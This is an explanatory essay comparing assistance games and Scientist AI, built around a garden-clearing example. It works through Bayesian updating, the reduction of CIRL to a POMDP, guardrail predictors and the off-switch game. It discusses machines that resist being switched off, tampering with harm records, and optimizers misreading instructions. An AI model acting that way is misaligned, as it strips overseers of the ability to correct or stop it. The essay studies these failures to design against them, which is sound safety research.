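# Are human objectives just another unknown in an AI system's model of the world?

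## Assistance games, Scientist AI and the question between them

Assistance games and Scientist AI are two proposals for building advanced AI systems that people could safely rely on. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both work toward the person's goals, but only the person knows them. Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Scientist AI is a design for a system that estimates how probable statements about the world are and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the work on it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

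The machine in an assistance game keeps probabilities over what a person wants, while Scientist AI keeps probabilities over theories of how the world works. But people are part of the world, and what a woman wants done with her garden seems to be one more fact about her, like her age or her allergies. If so, a good enough model of the world already contains what the machine in an assistance game is trying to learn. The designs would then differ only in that the machine in an assistance game acts on its probabilities and Scientist AI reports them. There are reasons to doubt that a person's wants are just another fact about the world, and they come from game theory and psychology as much as from moral philosophy.

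### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Both designs rely on Bayesian inference, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. For example, a man looks out of his window in the morning and sees wet grass. He slept through the night, so he does not know whether it rained.

It rains on one night in five where he lives, so the probability of rain before he looks is 0.2. This is the *prior*. If it rained, the probability that the grass is wet is 0.9. If it didn't, the probability is 0.1, because dew or a sprinkler could also have wet the grass. These two numbers are *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "rain and wet grass" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "no rain and wet grass". The total probability of wet grass is therefore 0.26, and the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, is 0.18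 / 0.26, or about 69 percent. This is the *posterior*.

He repeats the step with each new piece of evidence. Suppose he now notices that the road is wet too, and that the likelihoods are again 0.9 and 0.1. The old posterior becomes the new prior, and the probability of rain rises to about 95 percent. The result also depends on the initial prior. With a prior of 2 percent, as in a desert, the wet grass alone would have raised the probability only to about 16 percent.

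Last night's rain is a *latent variable* in this calculation, meaning that he never observes it directly but infers it from its effects. Latent variables are common in science, and one example is the temperature of the sun's core, where nobody has put a thermometer. The calculation assumes that it either rained or didn't, so the 69 percent is a probability about a definite fact. Nobody would question that assumption about rain, but it becomes a real issue with human wishes.

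### Assistance games

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes what he calls the standard model of AI. People write down an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works for chess. Russell thinks it a mistake for machines that act in the open world, because people can almost never state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective may take steps to make sure that nobody stops it. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he proposed three principles to replace the standard model:

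1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of whole futures, including gambles between them, so a taste for tea is only a tiny part of that ranking. He uses "behaviour" to include commands, requests, permissions and inaction, as well as the objects and institutions people have made.

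The assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then Russell's doctoral student, worked out the basic version with Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in 2016. A human acts, a machine acts, the world moves to a new state, and both players receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on an unknown quantity θ, called the *objective parameter*, which fixes how much the human values each outcome. The human knows θ, while the machine has only a prior over it, which it updates as the human acts. The machine chooses its actions to maximize the expected payoff.

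Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors called their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Plain inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique for inferring someone's goals from a record of their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell illustrated the difference in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A robot watches a man get up, wash his face and fetch a coffee. If it infers his goals and naively adopts them as its own, it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. In the assistance game, the robot makes the coffee while the man is washing.

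He thought another difference mattered more. The older technique assumes that the person behaves as they would if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person knows that the machine is learning from them and may change their behavior to be more informative, for example by slowing down a demonstration or just saying what they want. The evidence about θ therefore comes from someone who benefits if the machine interprets it correctly.

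Russell thinks his model differs from the standard one mainly because the machine can keep receiving information about the objective while it is running. He grants that if no more evidence could ever arrive, the machine could average over the possible objectives and treat the average as a fixed goal, and its uncertainty would make no practical difference. But this doesn't work if the person can still give the machine more evidence.

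So far, assistance games are mostly a way of thinking about the problem, and Hadfield-Menell called them "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He did not expect that using 2021 techniques to design a system as the solution to such a game would by itself do much to reduce existential risk, because the Bayesian inference available then fell well short of what a truly advanced system would need. Researchers have extended the basic game to cover people who make mistakes, people who do not know their own preferences, and several people or several machines. Each extension relaxes an assumption of the basic game. The most important assumption for what follows is that θ exists and the human knows it.

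### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building AI without a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they trace the danger of advanced AI to agency, which they break down into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They think a system would need all three to pose this danger, so they want to build one that is intelligent but has no preferences and as little ability to act as possible.

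Their system has two components. One is a *world model*, a probability distribution over theories that would explain the observations. The posterior of each complete theory τ is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, as with the wet grass. The prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable, so its likelihood must be about a thousand times higher for the two posteriors to be equal.

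The other component answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories have equal posterior probability, and a proposed action has a 40 percent chance of injuring someone under one and no chance under the other. The component would put the chance of injury at 20 percent. A system that had settled on a single theory would answer either 40 percent or zero, and the confident zero is the kind of error that Bengio and colleagues most want to avoid. Since no computer can enumerate every theory, they plan to train a neural network to approximate the average.

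LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a sample query in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. LawZero now calls the question-answering part of its system the Predictor. The Predictor's output is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true, whereas a chatbot's language model gives probabilities for which words come next in a text. For this purpose, LawZero wants to rewrite the training text so that it records that somebody made a claim instead of stating the claim as fact, a step it calls contextualization.

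A system that only answers questions can still serve as a *guardrail* for other AI systems. Before an action goes ahead or an answer goes out, the Predictor estimates the probability that harm will follow, and the surrounding software blocks the action or answer if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of separate software that proposes to install a patch. A deployment layer compares the Predictor's forecasts with preset safety thresholds before permitting the installation. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. That risk is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the software withholds the 55 percent figure. In the 2026 version of the design, the test compares the risk of answering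 with the risk of staying silent, so the system is not held responsible for harm that would have happened anyway.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, leave the definition of harm to the designers, who describe the harmful event in ordinary language. They concede that choosing the right event is a very difficult question, which they do not resolve. The Predictor spreads its probability over several readings of the description, and a plausible reading on which the action is harmful raises the estimated probability of harm, making the action more likely to be blocked. Their 2025 proposal treated human instructions in the same way. Scientist AI therefore already seems to include some uncertainty about what people want, since uncertainty about what its designers meant by a word is uncertainty about what they had in mind.

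Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its formal safety argument appeared in July 2026. The accompanying press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), announced that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under stated conditions. The central theorem bounds that chance by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that score about equally well on the training objective, and the factor by which training could raise that share. The algebra takes a few lines, but the researchers rely on plausibility arguments to claim that both numbers are small, mainly that serious harm would take many coordinated errors and that nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

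The same paper also lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm, and it does not cover the safety of acting systems that engineers might build on top of the Predictor. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that the work is "currently underway", with tests of each component at increasing scales. In 2026, Scientist AI is best thought of as a specification with a conditional safety argument.

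### The shrub in the garden

A woman asks a machine to clear her garden. An old shrub with some brown leaves stands in one corner. The machine is uncertain whether the shrub is diseased. It is also uncertain whether she wants a bare lawn or wants the weeds and rubbish removed and the shrub kept.

Both unknowns affect what the machine should do, and digging up a shrub is hard to undo. If she wants a bare lawn, the machine should remove the shrub whatever its health. If she wants to keep it, a healthy shrub should stay in place, while a diseased one may need treatment or may be past saving.

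The brown leaves are evidence about the disease, and a laboratory test would settle it. Her choice of words is evidence about what she wants, and so is the bench she has placed facing the shrub. A receipt for fungicide in the shed is evidence about both, because it makes it more probable that the shrub has been ill and that she cares whether it lives.

An assistance-game machine would start with a prior over her wishes, update it on the bench and the receipt, and then choose between digging up the shrub, leaving it alone and asking her. Scientist AI would not choose an action. It would assign one probability to "the shrub is diseased" and another to "she would be upset to find the shrub gone". The two answers would have the same format, although the first is about a plant and the second is about a person's objectives. Are these two unknowns of the same kind?

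It is natural to treat human objectives as another unknown in the machine's model of the world. Like theories of the world, they are latent variables with effects the machine can observe, and a single probability distribution can cover both. The *reduction* is the claim that uncertainty about human objectives is a case of uncertainty about theories of the world. If the reduction holds, adding a rule to LawZero's Predictor for choosing actions by their expected value to the human would produce something very like Russell's machine. LawZero has safety reasons for not wanting to add that rule, but those reasons concern how the system acts, not how it infers human objectives.

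A more guarded answer is that the unknowns are of one kind but her wish has a special role in the design, because it determines what "best" means, while the disease affects only which action is best given what she wants. Being unsure of her wish gives the machine a reason to leave final decisions with her, and Russell reports a result that such a machine never gains by preventing the person from switching it off. An objector can reply that a laboratory test is also worth waiting for, so the value of finding out is not unique to wishes. The defender then needs another difference, and the most likely one is that the woman, unlike the shrub or the fungus, knows the answer, shares the payoff, and adjusts what she does and says because the machine is learning from her.

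The answer no is the most radical, because it questions the wet-grass calculation's assumption that there is a fact to be uncertain about. Perhaps she has never thought about the shrub. When the machine asks whether she wants to keep it, she may form a view on the spot, and a differently worded question might have led her to a different one. Or perhaps she wants it gone this year but will miss it in ten. Russell asks whether the machine should try to help the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. If two people share the garden and disagree, it is not obvious that they, as a pair, want anything in particular. In cases like these, a machine could still calculate a 0.7 probability that she wants to keep the shrub, but there might be no fact about what she wants for that probability to describe.

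## The case that one probability distribution covers people and the world

Suppose for now that the woman with the garden has a definite wish about her shrub and knows what it is, while the machine doesn't. Then the argument for the reduction is largely mathematical. The standard way of solving an assistance game already combines her wish and the garden's condition in a single state, with one probability distribution over it.

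### Decisions with a hidden state

Decision theorists use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, to model someone who acts repeatedly without seeing everything that matters. It consists of:

- states *s*, each a full description of how things stand at one moment;
- actions *a*;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′;
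- a reward function R(s, a), the value of taking action *a* in state *s*;
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of seeing *o* when action *a* has led to state s′;
- a starting distribution over states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. "Partially observable" means that the decision-maker sees only the observations, not the state itself. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the decision-maker sees the state directly.

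Since the state is hidden, the decision-maker keeps a belief b(s), which is a probability for each state. After taking action *a* and seeing *o*, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the system computes the right-hand side for every state and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the wet-grass calculation with an extra sum that accounts for possible changes since the last observation.

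A gardener caring for a shrub that may have a fungal disease faces a small POMDP. The states are "healthy" and "diseased", the actions are spraying, sending a leaf for testing and waiting, and the observations are leaf colours and laboratory reports. Spraying would waste money on a healthy shrub but might save a diseased one. The gardener knows his objective, but he doesn't know how good it would be to spray because he doesn't know whether the shrub is diseased.

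### The person as part of the environment

An assistance game has two decision-makers, so it isn't yet a POMDP. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game by a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that depend on both the human's and the robot's actions, and a shared reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The game starts by drawing the world state s₀ and the objective parameter θ together from a single distribution, P₀(s₀, θ).

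We can turn the game into a POMDP by holding the human's policy fixed. This policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), gives the probability of each action in each situation. The machine has the policy but not the value of θ. The conversion takes four steps.

1. Enlarge the state to the pair (s, θ). The pair starts out with the distribution P₀, and θ stays the same throughout.
2. Absorb the human's actions into the transitions. The chance of moving from (s, θ) to (s′, θ) when the machine does a_R is the sum, over all her possible actions, of π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R).
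3. Average the reward in the same way, weighting R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) by the probability of each of her actions.
4. Let the machine observe *s* and her latest action, but not θ.

Only one decision-maker is left. To the machine, what she does is now one more thing that happens in the world, with definite probabilities once θ is given. The belief update for θ also becomes very simple:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ).

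The transition probabilities cancel because the next state doesn't depend on θ once both players have acted. Her policy is now the likelihood, as the chance of wet grass after rain was in the earlier example.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a robot learns how much a person values paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1, and the robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. Suppose she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The robot can then make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. At the mean value, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, the mixed batch is worth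 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

Every number in the calculation stays the same if θ is instead the price that a buyer will pay tomorrow for a paperclip, 1 − θ is the price of a staple, and the person has seen the price list but the robot hasn't. The mathematics is the same whether θ is a fact about the person's tastes or a fact about the market, which is perhaps the simplest argument for treating human objectives as just another unknown.

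Researchers who build assistants rely on this equivalence. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit Rohin Shah and his co-authors with showing that finding the machine's best response to a fixed human policy is the same problem as solving a POMDP with one decision-maker. The *AssistanceZero* assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Here θ is the house the player has in mind, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible grids of blocks. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. The broken block was evidence about a hidden state, much as a laboratory report would be.

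The person's announcement of her whole objective can also be an observation. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a game in which θ is a separate number for every possible state of the world. The person reveals all these numbers at a random moment, and the machine can't learn about them before then. A gardener waiting for a laboratory report is in much the same position if the report will settle the diagnosis but he doesn't know which day it will come.

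The hidden state can include unknown facts about a person other than θ. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, consider an assistant that only gives advice, for instance to an architect designing a house for new clients. People sometimes reject good advice, so a rejection may reflect the person's goal or a bias in how she decides. The assistant starts with prior distributions over both and updates a joint belief each time she responds. De Peuter and Kaski include her response to advice in the transition probabilities, using the same kind of sum as in step 2. In their simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, an assistant that inferred and allowed for biases did better than one that ignored them. The people being advised were also simulated, so these experiments don't show how well such a model would fit real people.

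The weakest point in the conversion is the assumption that the human's policy is fixed, since a person who adapts to the machine isn't obviously part of the environment. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats a cooking task as a POMDP as long as the human behaves independently of the robot, and as a game when she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise contrast their game with an earlier model that treated the human as part of the environment, and they consider the difference crucial for representing her incentive to teach.

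Yet they also prove that a POMDP exists for the full game. They imagine a coordinator who can't see θ. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human, specifying what she should do for each value of θ. The state of the coordinator's problem is again the pair (s, θ), and the optimal robot needs to track only the visible state and its belief about θ. This approach is computationally demanding, because with three possible human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at every step. It is also unrealistic, because a person can't be programmed to follow a coordinator's rule, as the 2016 paper acknowledges.

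The theorem therefore describes the best that a perfectly coordinated pair could do, not how a real person and a real machine would come to coordinate. But it does seem to settle where her objective belongs in the mathematics, even when both players adapt. Her objective is one part of the state, and the state of the world is the other. In the 2016 game only her objective is hidden, because both players can see the world. Shah and his co-authors extended such assistants to partially observable settings, as De Peuter and Kaski note, and there the shrub's disease could be hidden along with her wish. Whether the machine's conduct changes what her actions reveal is a separate dispute about the likelihood.

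Some of the field's language already treats a human's private information as part of the world. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues including Russell, studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. It describes what the human sees and the assistant doesn't as "a latent state of the world".

### A known utility over larger outcomes

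Someone may accept all this and still think that an unknown utility function is different from an unknown state. The gardener is unsure about a plant but knows what he values, while the machine doesn't know what to value.

The answer is that an unknown utility function can always be rewritten as a known one. Let U_θ(x) be the value of outcome *x* to a person whose objective parameter is θ. Define a new function V(x, θ) = U_θ(x), which takes the outcome and the parameter together. The machine has all of V. What it lacks is the knowledge of which pair (x, θ) will be the actual one. For any action *a*,

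Σ_θ P(θ) Σₓ P(x | a, θ) U_θ(x) = Σ₍ₓ,θ₎ P(x, θ | a) V(x, θ).

The left side is an average over utility functions, and the right side is an average over outcomes with a single fixed utility. The two sides are equal for every action, so a machine that maximizes one also maximizes the other, and an observer could not tell from its choices which description its designers had in mind.

This is how people ordinarily think about rain. An umbrella is worth carrying if it rains and a nuisance if it doesn't. The man at the window doesn't say that his utility function for umbrellas is unknown to him. He says that he doesn't know whether it will rain. For the garden, the machine's function V might look like this, in arbitrary units:

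| Outcome | She wants a bare lawn | She wants to keep the shrub |
|---|---|---|
| Shrub gone | 10 | −50 |
| Shrub standing | 0 | 10 |

Each column is a utility function over two outcomes, and the machine doesn't know which column applies. But it has the whole table, which is a single utility function over four outcomes.

The economist John Harsanyi made this move in the 1960s for games in which the players don't know one another's payoffs. He had chance draw each player's "type", which fixes the player's payoffs and private information, from a distribution that all the players know. This turned a game with unknown payoffs into a game with known payoffs and an unseen chance event at the start. An assistance game is defined the same way, with θ drawn at the start and a known reward function that takes θ as an argument.

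The rewriting depends on a common scale for the two columns, which is easy to miss. We have to decide how her loss of 50 when she wants to keep the shrub compares with her gain of 10 when she wants a lawn. With the numbers in the table, digging up the shrub has the higher expected value whenever the probability that she wants to keep it is below 1/7, or about 14 percent. If we multiply the right-hand column by ten, a woman who wants to keep the shrub still has exactly the same preferences, including between gambles, and she'll make the same choices if she chooses without error. But the machine's threshold drops to 1/61, or under 2 percent.

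The man with the umbrella has less of this problem, because he will live through both wet and dry days and can weigh a soaking against wasted effort. The woman never chooses between being someone who wants a lawn and being someone who wants a shrub, so her choices don't show how the two columns compare, and the designers have to decide how to scale one against the other.

I think this disanalogy is real, and it limits what the rewriting proves. It isn't clear that it damages the reduction, though.

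The machine uses the scale when it compares actions, but its posterior over her wishes doesn't depend on the scale as long as the likelihoods stay the same. An assistance game also needs such a scale, which its designers set when they write the reward function. So the difficulty concerns how to act on a posterior over wishes, and doesn't settle whether that posterior is part of the posterior over the world.

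### Harm inside a theory

Scientist AI leads to the same place from the other direction. In an assistance game θ never changes, so each value of θ gives the machine one complete account of how the garden and its owner will behave. If she wants to keep the shrub, she'll probably water it, and if she wants a lawn, she probably won't. But a complete account of how the world works, people included, is just what the report has been calling a world theory τ. The probability of a wish is then the total probability of all the theories that contain it:

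P(θ | D) = Σ P(τ | D), summed over every theory τ in which her objective is θ,

where D stands for the data so far.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, represent harm by a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that H = 1 after a given action depends on the theory. They allow this probability to come from a fixed definition of which states are harmful, from records of past harm, or from a language model that encodes human preferences and produces a definition, perhaps unreliably. In each case, they assume that the posterior over theories already includes any ambiguity in the meaning of "harm".

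Two theories might agree about fungi, soil and weather but differ on whether losing the shrub would harm the woman. If both predict that digging will certainly destroy the shrub, and the posterior gives 0.7 to the theory on which the loss harms her and 0.3 to the other, then the average probability of harm from digging is 0.7. The uncertainty is entirely about her, but the calculation is the same as it would be if the theories differed on whether the roots could survive.

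In the 2024 paper's experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and there is one hidden list of the same length, *v*. An option's average payoff is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and individual payoffs vary randomly around that average. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists. Each implies a probability for every sequence of choices and payoffs, so Bengio and colleagues assign each list its own theory, which makes inferring the list equivalent to inferring the theory. They define harm as a payoff above a certain threshold, which makes the device explode. This is meant to imitate cases in which what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The agent can therefore use one posterior over the hidden list to predict both an option's payoff and its danger.

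The hidden list is a rather weak stand-in for an objective, since no person's behaviour reveals it. A more serious limitation concerns the theorem that the true theory eventually dominates the others. Its proof for independent data assumes that every two theories predict different observations. Two theories that differ only in what counts as harm may predict exactly the same observations, and then no amount of data will change their relative odds.

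In the paper's own example of this, one theory sets H = 1 when harm has occurred, and the other sets H = 1 when somebody has recorded harm as having occurred. As long as the recording works properly, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the recording ever fails, the data will match the second theory's predictions, so the evidence will favour the wrong theory. The researchers propose keeping both theories under consideration and judging an action by the more cautious one, which could help the system avoid a first act of tampering.

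This problem may not count against the reduction, because it isn't peculiar to values. Rival physical theories can also agree on all the available data. And theories about what harms the woman usually have different consequences. If losing the shrub harms her, she is more likely to protest or to buy a new one. The trouble seems to arise only where the meaning of "harm" doesn't depend on anything anyone says or does, and it's not obvious how common such cases are.

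The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI also treats the meaning of an instruction as an unknown. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small ambiguity in a safety instruction can become a large problem when a capable system searches for plans that satisfy the wording. For example, "clear the garden" could mean removing the weeds or removing every plant, and a powerful optimizer that silently adopted the wrong reading could dig up the whole garden. They also argue that a system can model agents, such as human beings, scientifically without being an agent itself. The reduction depends on this, because it puts people's aims inside the model and requires the system doing the modelling to have no aims.

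How to build this is still an open problem. The 2024 paper leaves the process that would generate data about harm to future work, and its unsolved questions include how to translate natural-language rules into variables with probabilities. For that translation, it suggests a distribution over formal readings of each rule. The claim that ambiguity about harm belongs in the posterior is therefore an assumption of the design that no working system at scale has confirmed.

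### She waters the shrub

An example shows why it may matter that one distribution covers both unknowns. The shrub is either diseased or healthy, and the woman wants either to keep it or to have a bare lawn. The machine assigns each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4 before it sees her water the shrub.

Somebody who wants a bare lawn has little reason to water a shrub that is about to be removed, so the likelihood of watering is 0.1 whether the shrub is healthy or diseased. Somebody who wants to keep the shrub is much more likely to water it. The likelihood is 0.6 if the shrub is healthy but drops to 0.4 if it's diseased, perhaps because wet soil can make a fungal infection worse.

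| Shrub | Her wish | Prior | Likelihood of watering | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Bare lawn | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 1/12 |
| Diseased | Keep it | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 4/12 |
| Healthy | Bare lawn | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 1/12 |
| Healthy | Keep it | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 6/12 |

The products add up to 0.3, and dividing each by 0.3 gives the last column. The probability that she wants to keep the shrub has risen from 0.50 to 10/12, or about 0.83. This is the inference that an assistance game is designed to make. The probability that the shrub is healthy has also risen, from 0.50 to 7/12, or about 0.58. Although nobody has looked at the leaves, the machine has learned something about the plant by watching her, because her actions depend on both her wish and the plant's health.

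What the watering shows about the shrub's health depends on what she wants. If the machine had been certain that she wanted a lawn, the watering would have been equally likely for a healthy and a diseased shrub, and the probability of health would have stayed at 0.50. If it had been certain that she wanted to keep the shrub, that probability would have risen to 0.60. The 0.58 is the average of these two, weighted by the updated probabilities of each wish. A machine with no hypotheses about what she wanted would have had no principled way to calculate it.

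Evidence about the world can also change the machine's estimate of what she wants. Suppose a laboratory now reports that the shrub is certainly diseased. Only the two "diseased" rows remain, with weights of 1 and 4, so the probability that she wants to keep the shrub falls from 0.83 to 0.80. A report that the shrub is healthy would have raised it to 6/7, or about 0.86. Before she picked up the watering can, neither report would have changed this probability, because the prior treated her wish and the shrub's health as independent. They became dependent once the machine saw an action that depends on both.

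Objects can provide this kind of evidence even when nobody is acting. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that the state of the world is a source of information about what people want, in addition to their demonstrations and stated preferences. To learn from the bench facing the shrub, for example, a machine needs a model that includes both her wishes and the bench's position, and in which her wishes help to explain that position.

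An engineer could still store the two unknowns separately, with one set of probabilities for the plant and another for the person. After the watering, the separate records would hold the correct figures of 0.58 and 0.83, but not the connection between them. When the laboratory reported disease, the machine's probability that she wants to keep the shrub would therefore stay at 0.83 instead of falling to 0.80.

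## The case that uncertainty about the objective does work of its own

The machine updated its probabilities after watching the woman water her shrub, but it still has to decide whether to dig. Advocates of assistance games think uncertainty about her wish starts to matter in its own right at this point. A machine that is unsure what she wants has a reason to ask her, to defer to her answer and to let her switch it off.

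Russell thinks his field overlooked uncertainty about the objective for decades. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed it knew its objective perfectly. A system that recommends medical treatments, for example, can't know in advance what the patient, the family, the doctors and the insurer each want. Russell also reports that a machine with this uncertainty will generally avoid changing things when it doesn't know their value to people.

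### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

Their game has a human, a robot and one action that the robot could take. The action is worth U to the human compared with doing nothing, and U may be negative. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

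- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene. The payoff is U.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

If the human is rational, she lets the action go ahead unless U, its value to her, is negative. Waiting for her decision is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. The better of the robot's other two choices, acting at once or switching itself off, is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, and it is worth strictly more if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is worth +10 and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 9.8 on average and waiting is worth 9.9,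 so even a very confident robot does slightly better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare this with a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers expected value, because the robot learns from her decision whether U is positive or negative.

The result changes if she makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and the stakes are +10 and −10 as before. If the robot's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, waiting is better only if *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, meaning she errs less often than the robot would. A robot that is certain of U should never wait for someone who might err. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

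They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead, and π′ is its slope. The first term is therefore large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on U. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if those overrides were random.

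Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. They also found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. A robot that is too sure of itself has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and is of little use. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli, Russell and two co-authors showed that a machine with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can do better for her by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal orders.

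### What an answer is worth in the garden

We can use the garden example to test whether her wish has a special role. The table repeats the machine's posterior after it saw her water the shrub, and adds a value for removing the shrub in each case. Leaving the shrub alone is worth 0.

| Shrub | Her wish | Posterior | Value of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Bare lawn | 1/12 | +10 |
| Diseased | Keep it | 4/12 | +2 |
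| Healthy | Bare lawn | 1/12 | +10 |
| Healthy | Keep it | 6/12 | −20 |

The +2 is based on the assumption that losing a diseased shrub is a small loss to her even if she is fond of it, perhaps because the fungus could spread. The expected value of removal is (10 + 8 + 10 − 120) / 12 = −7.67, so a machine that had to decide now would leave the shrub alone.

Now suppose it can find something out first. The value of learning a fact X is the expected value of the best choice after learning X, minus the value of the best choice now:

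Σₓ P(x) max(E[U | x], 0) − max(E[U], 0).

The probability that she wants a lawn is 2/12, and if the machine learns that she does, removal is worth 10. If it learns that she wants to keep the shrub, removal is worth −11.2 on average, so it leaves the shrub alone and gets 0. Learning her wish is therefore worth 2/12 × 10 = 1.67. The probability that a laboratory report shows disease is 5/12, in which case removal is worth 3.6 on average. If the shrub is healthy, the machine leaves it alone and gets 0. Learning the shrub's health is therefore worth 5/12 × 3.6 = 1.5.

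The machine uses the same formula to value the laboratory test and her answer, and the test is worth almost as much, 1.5 compared with 1.67. Learning both facts is worth 2.33, which is less than the sum of the two values because learning either fact can make the other unnecessary. The advantage of waiting in the off-switch game is also 2.33 if she knows both facts and answers rationally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues insist that the game must treat the human as someone who chooses. They show that if she is "an ordinary part of the environment", the robot never gains by waiting for her. By "ordinary" they mean that she presses the off switch with a fixed probability, whatever the action is worth. Their result doesn't refute the reduction, because converting an assistance game into a POMDP keeps the dependence of her actions on θ. Similarly, a laboratory's reports would be worthless if it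 sent them out at random, but real laboratories are still part of the world.

They also point out that a robot that knew her utility function exactly might still need an off switch, because she might know something about the world that it doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, generalizes this point. The human and the machine each see part of a hidden state, which can include facts of any kind. If the human sees everything the machine sees, always deferring is an optimal policy for the machine, even if neither knows the whole state. If the machine sees everything the human sees, never deferring is optimal.

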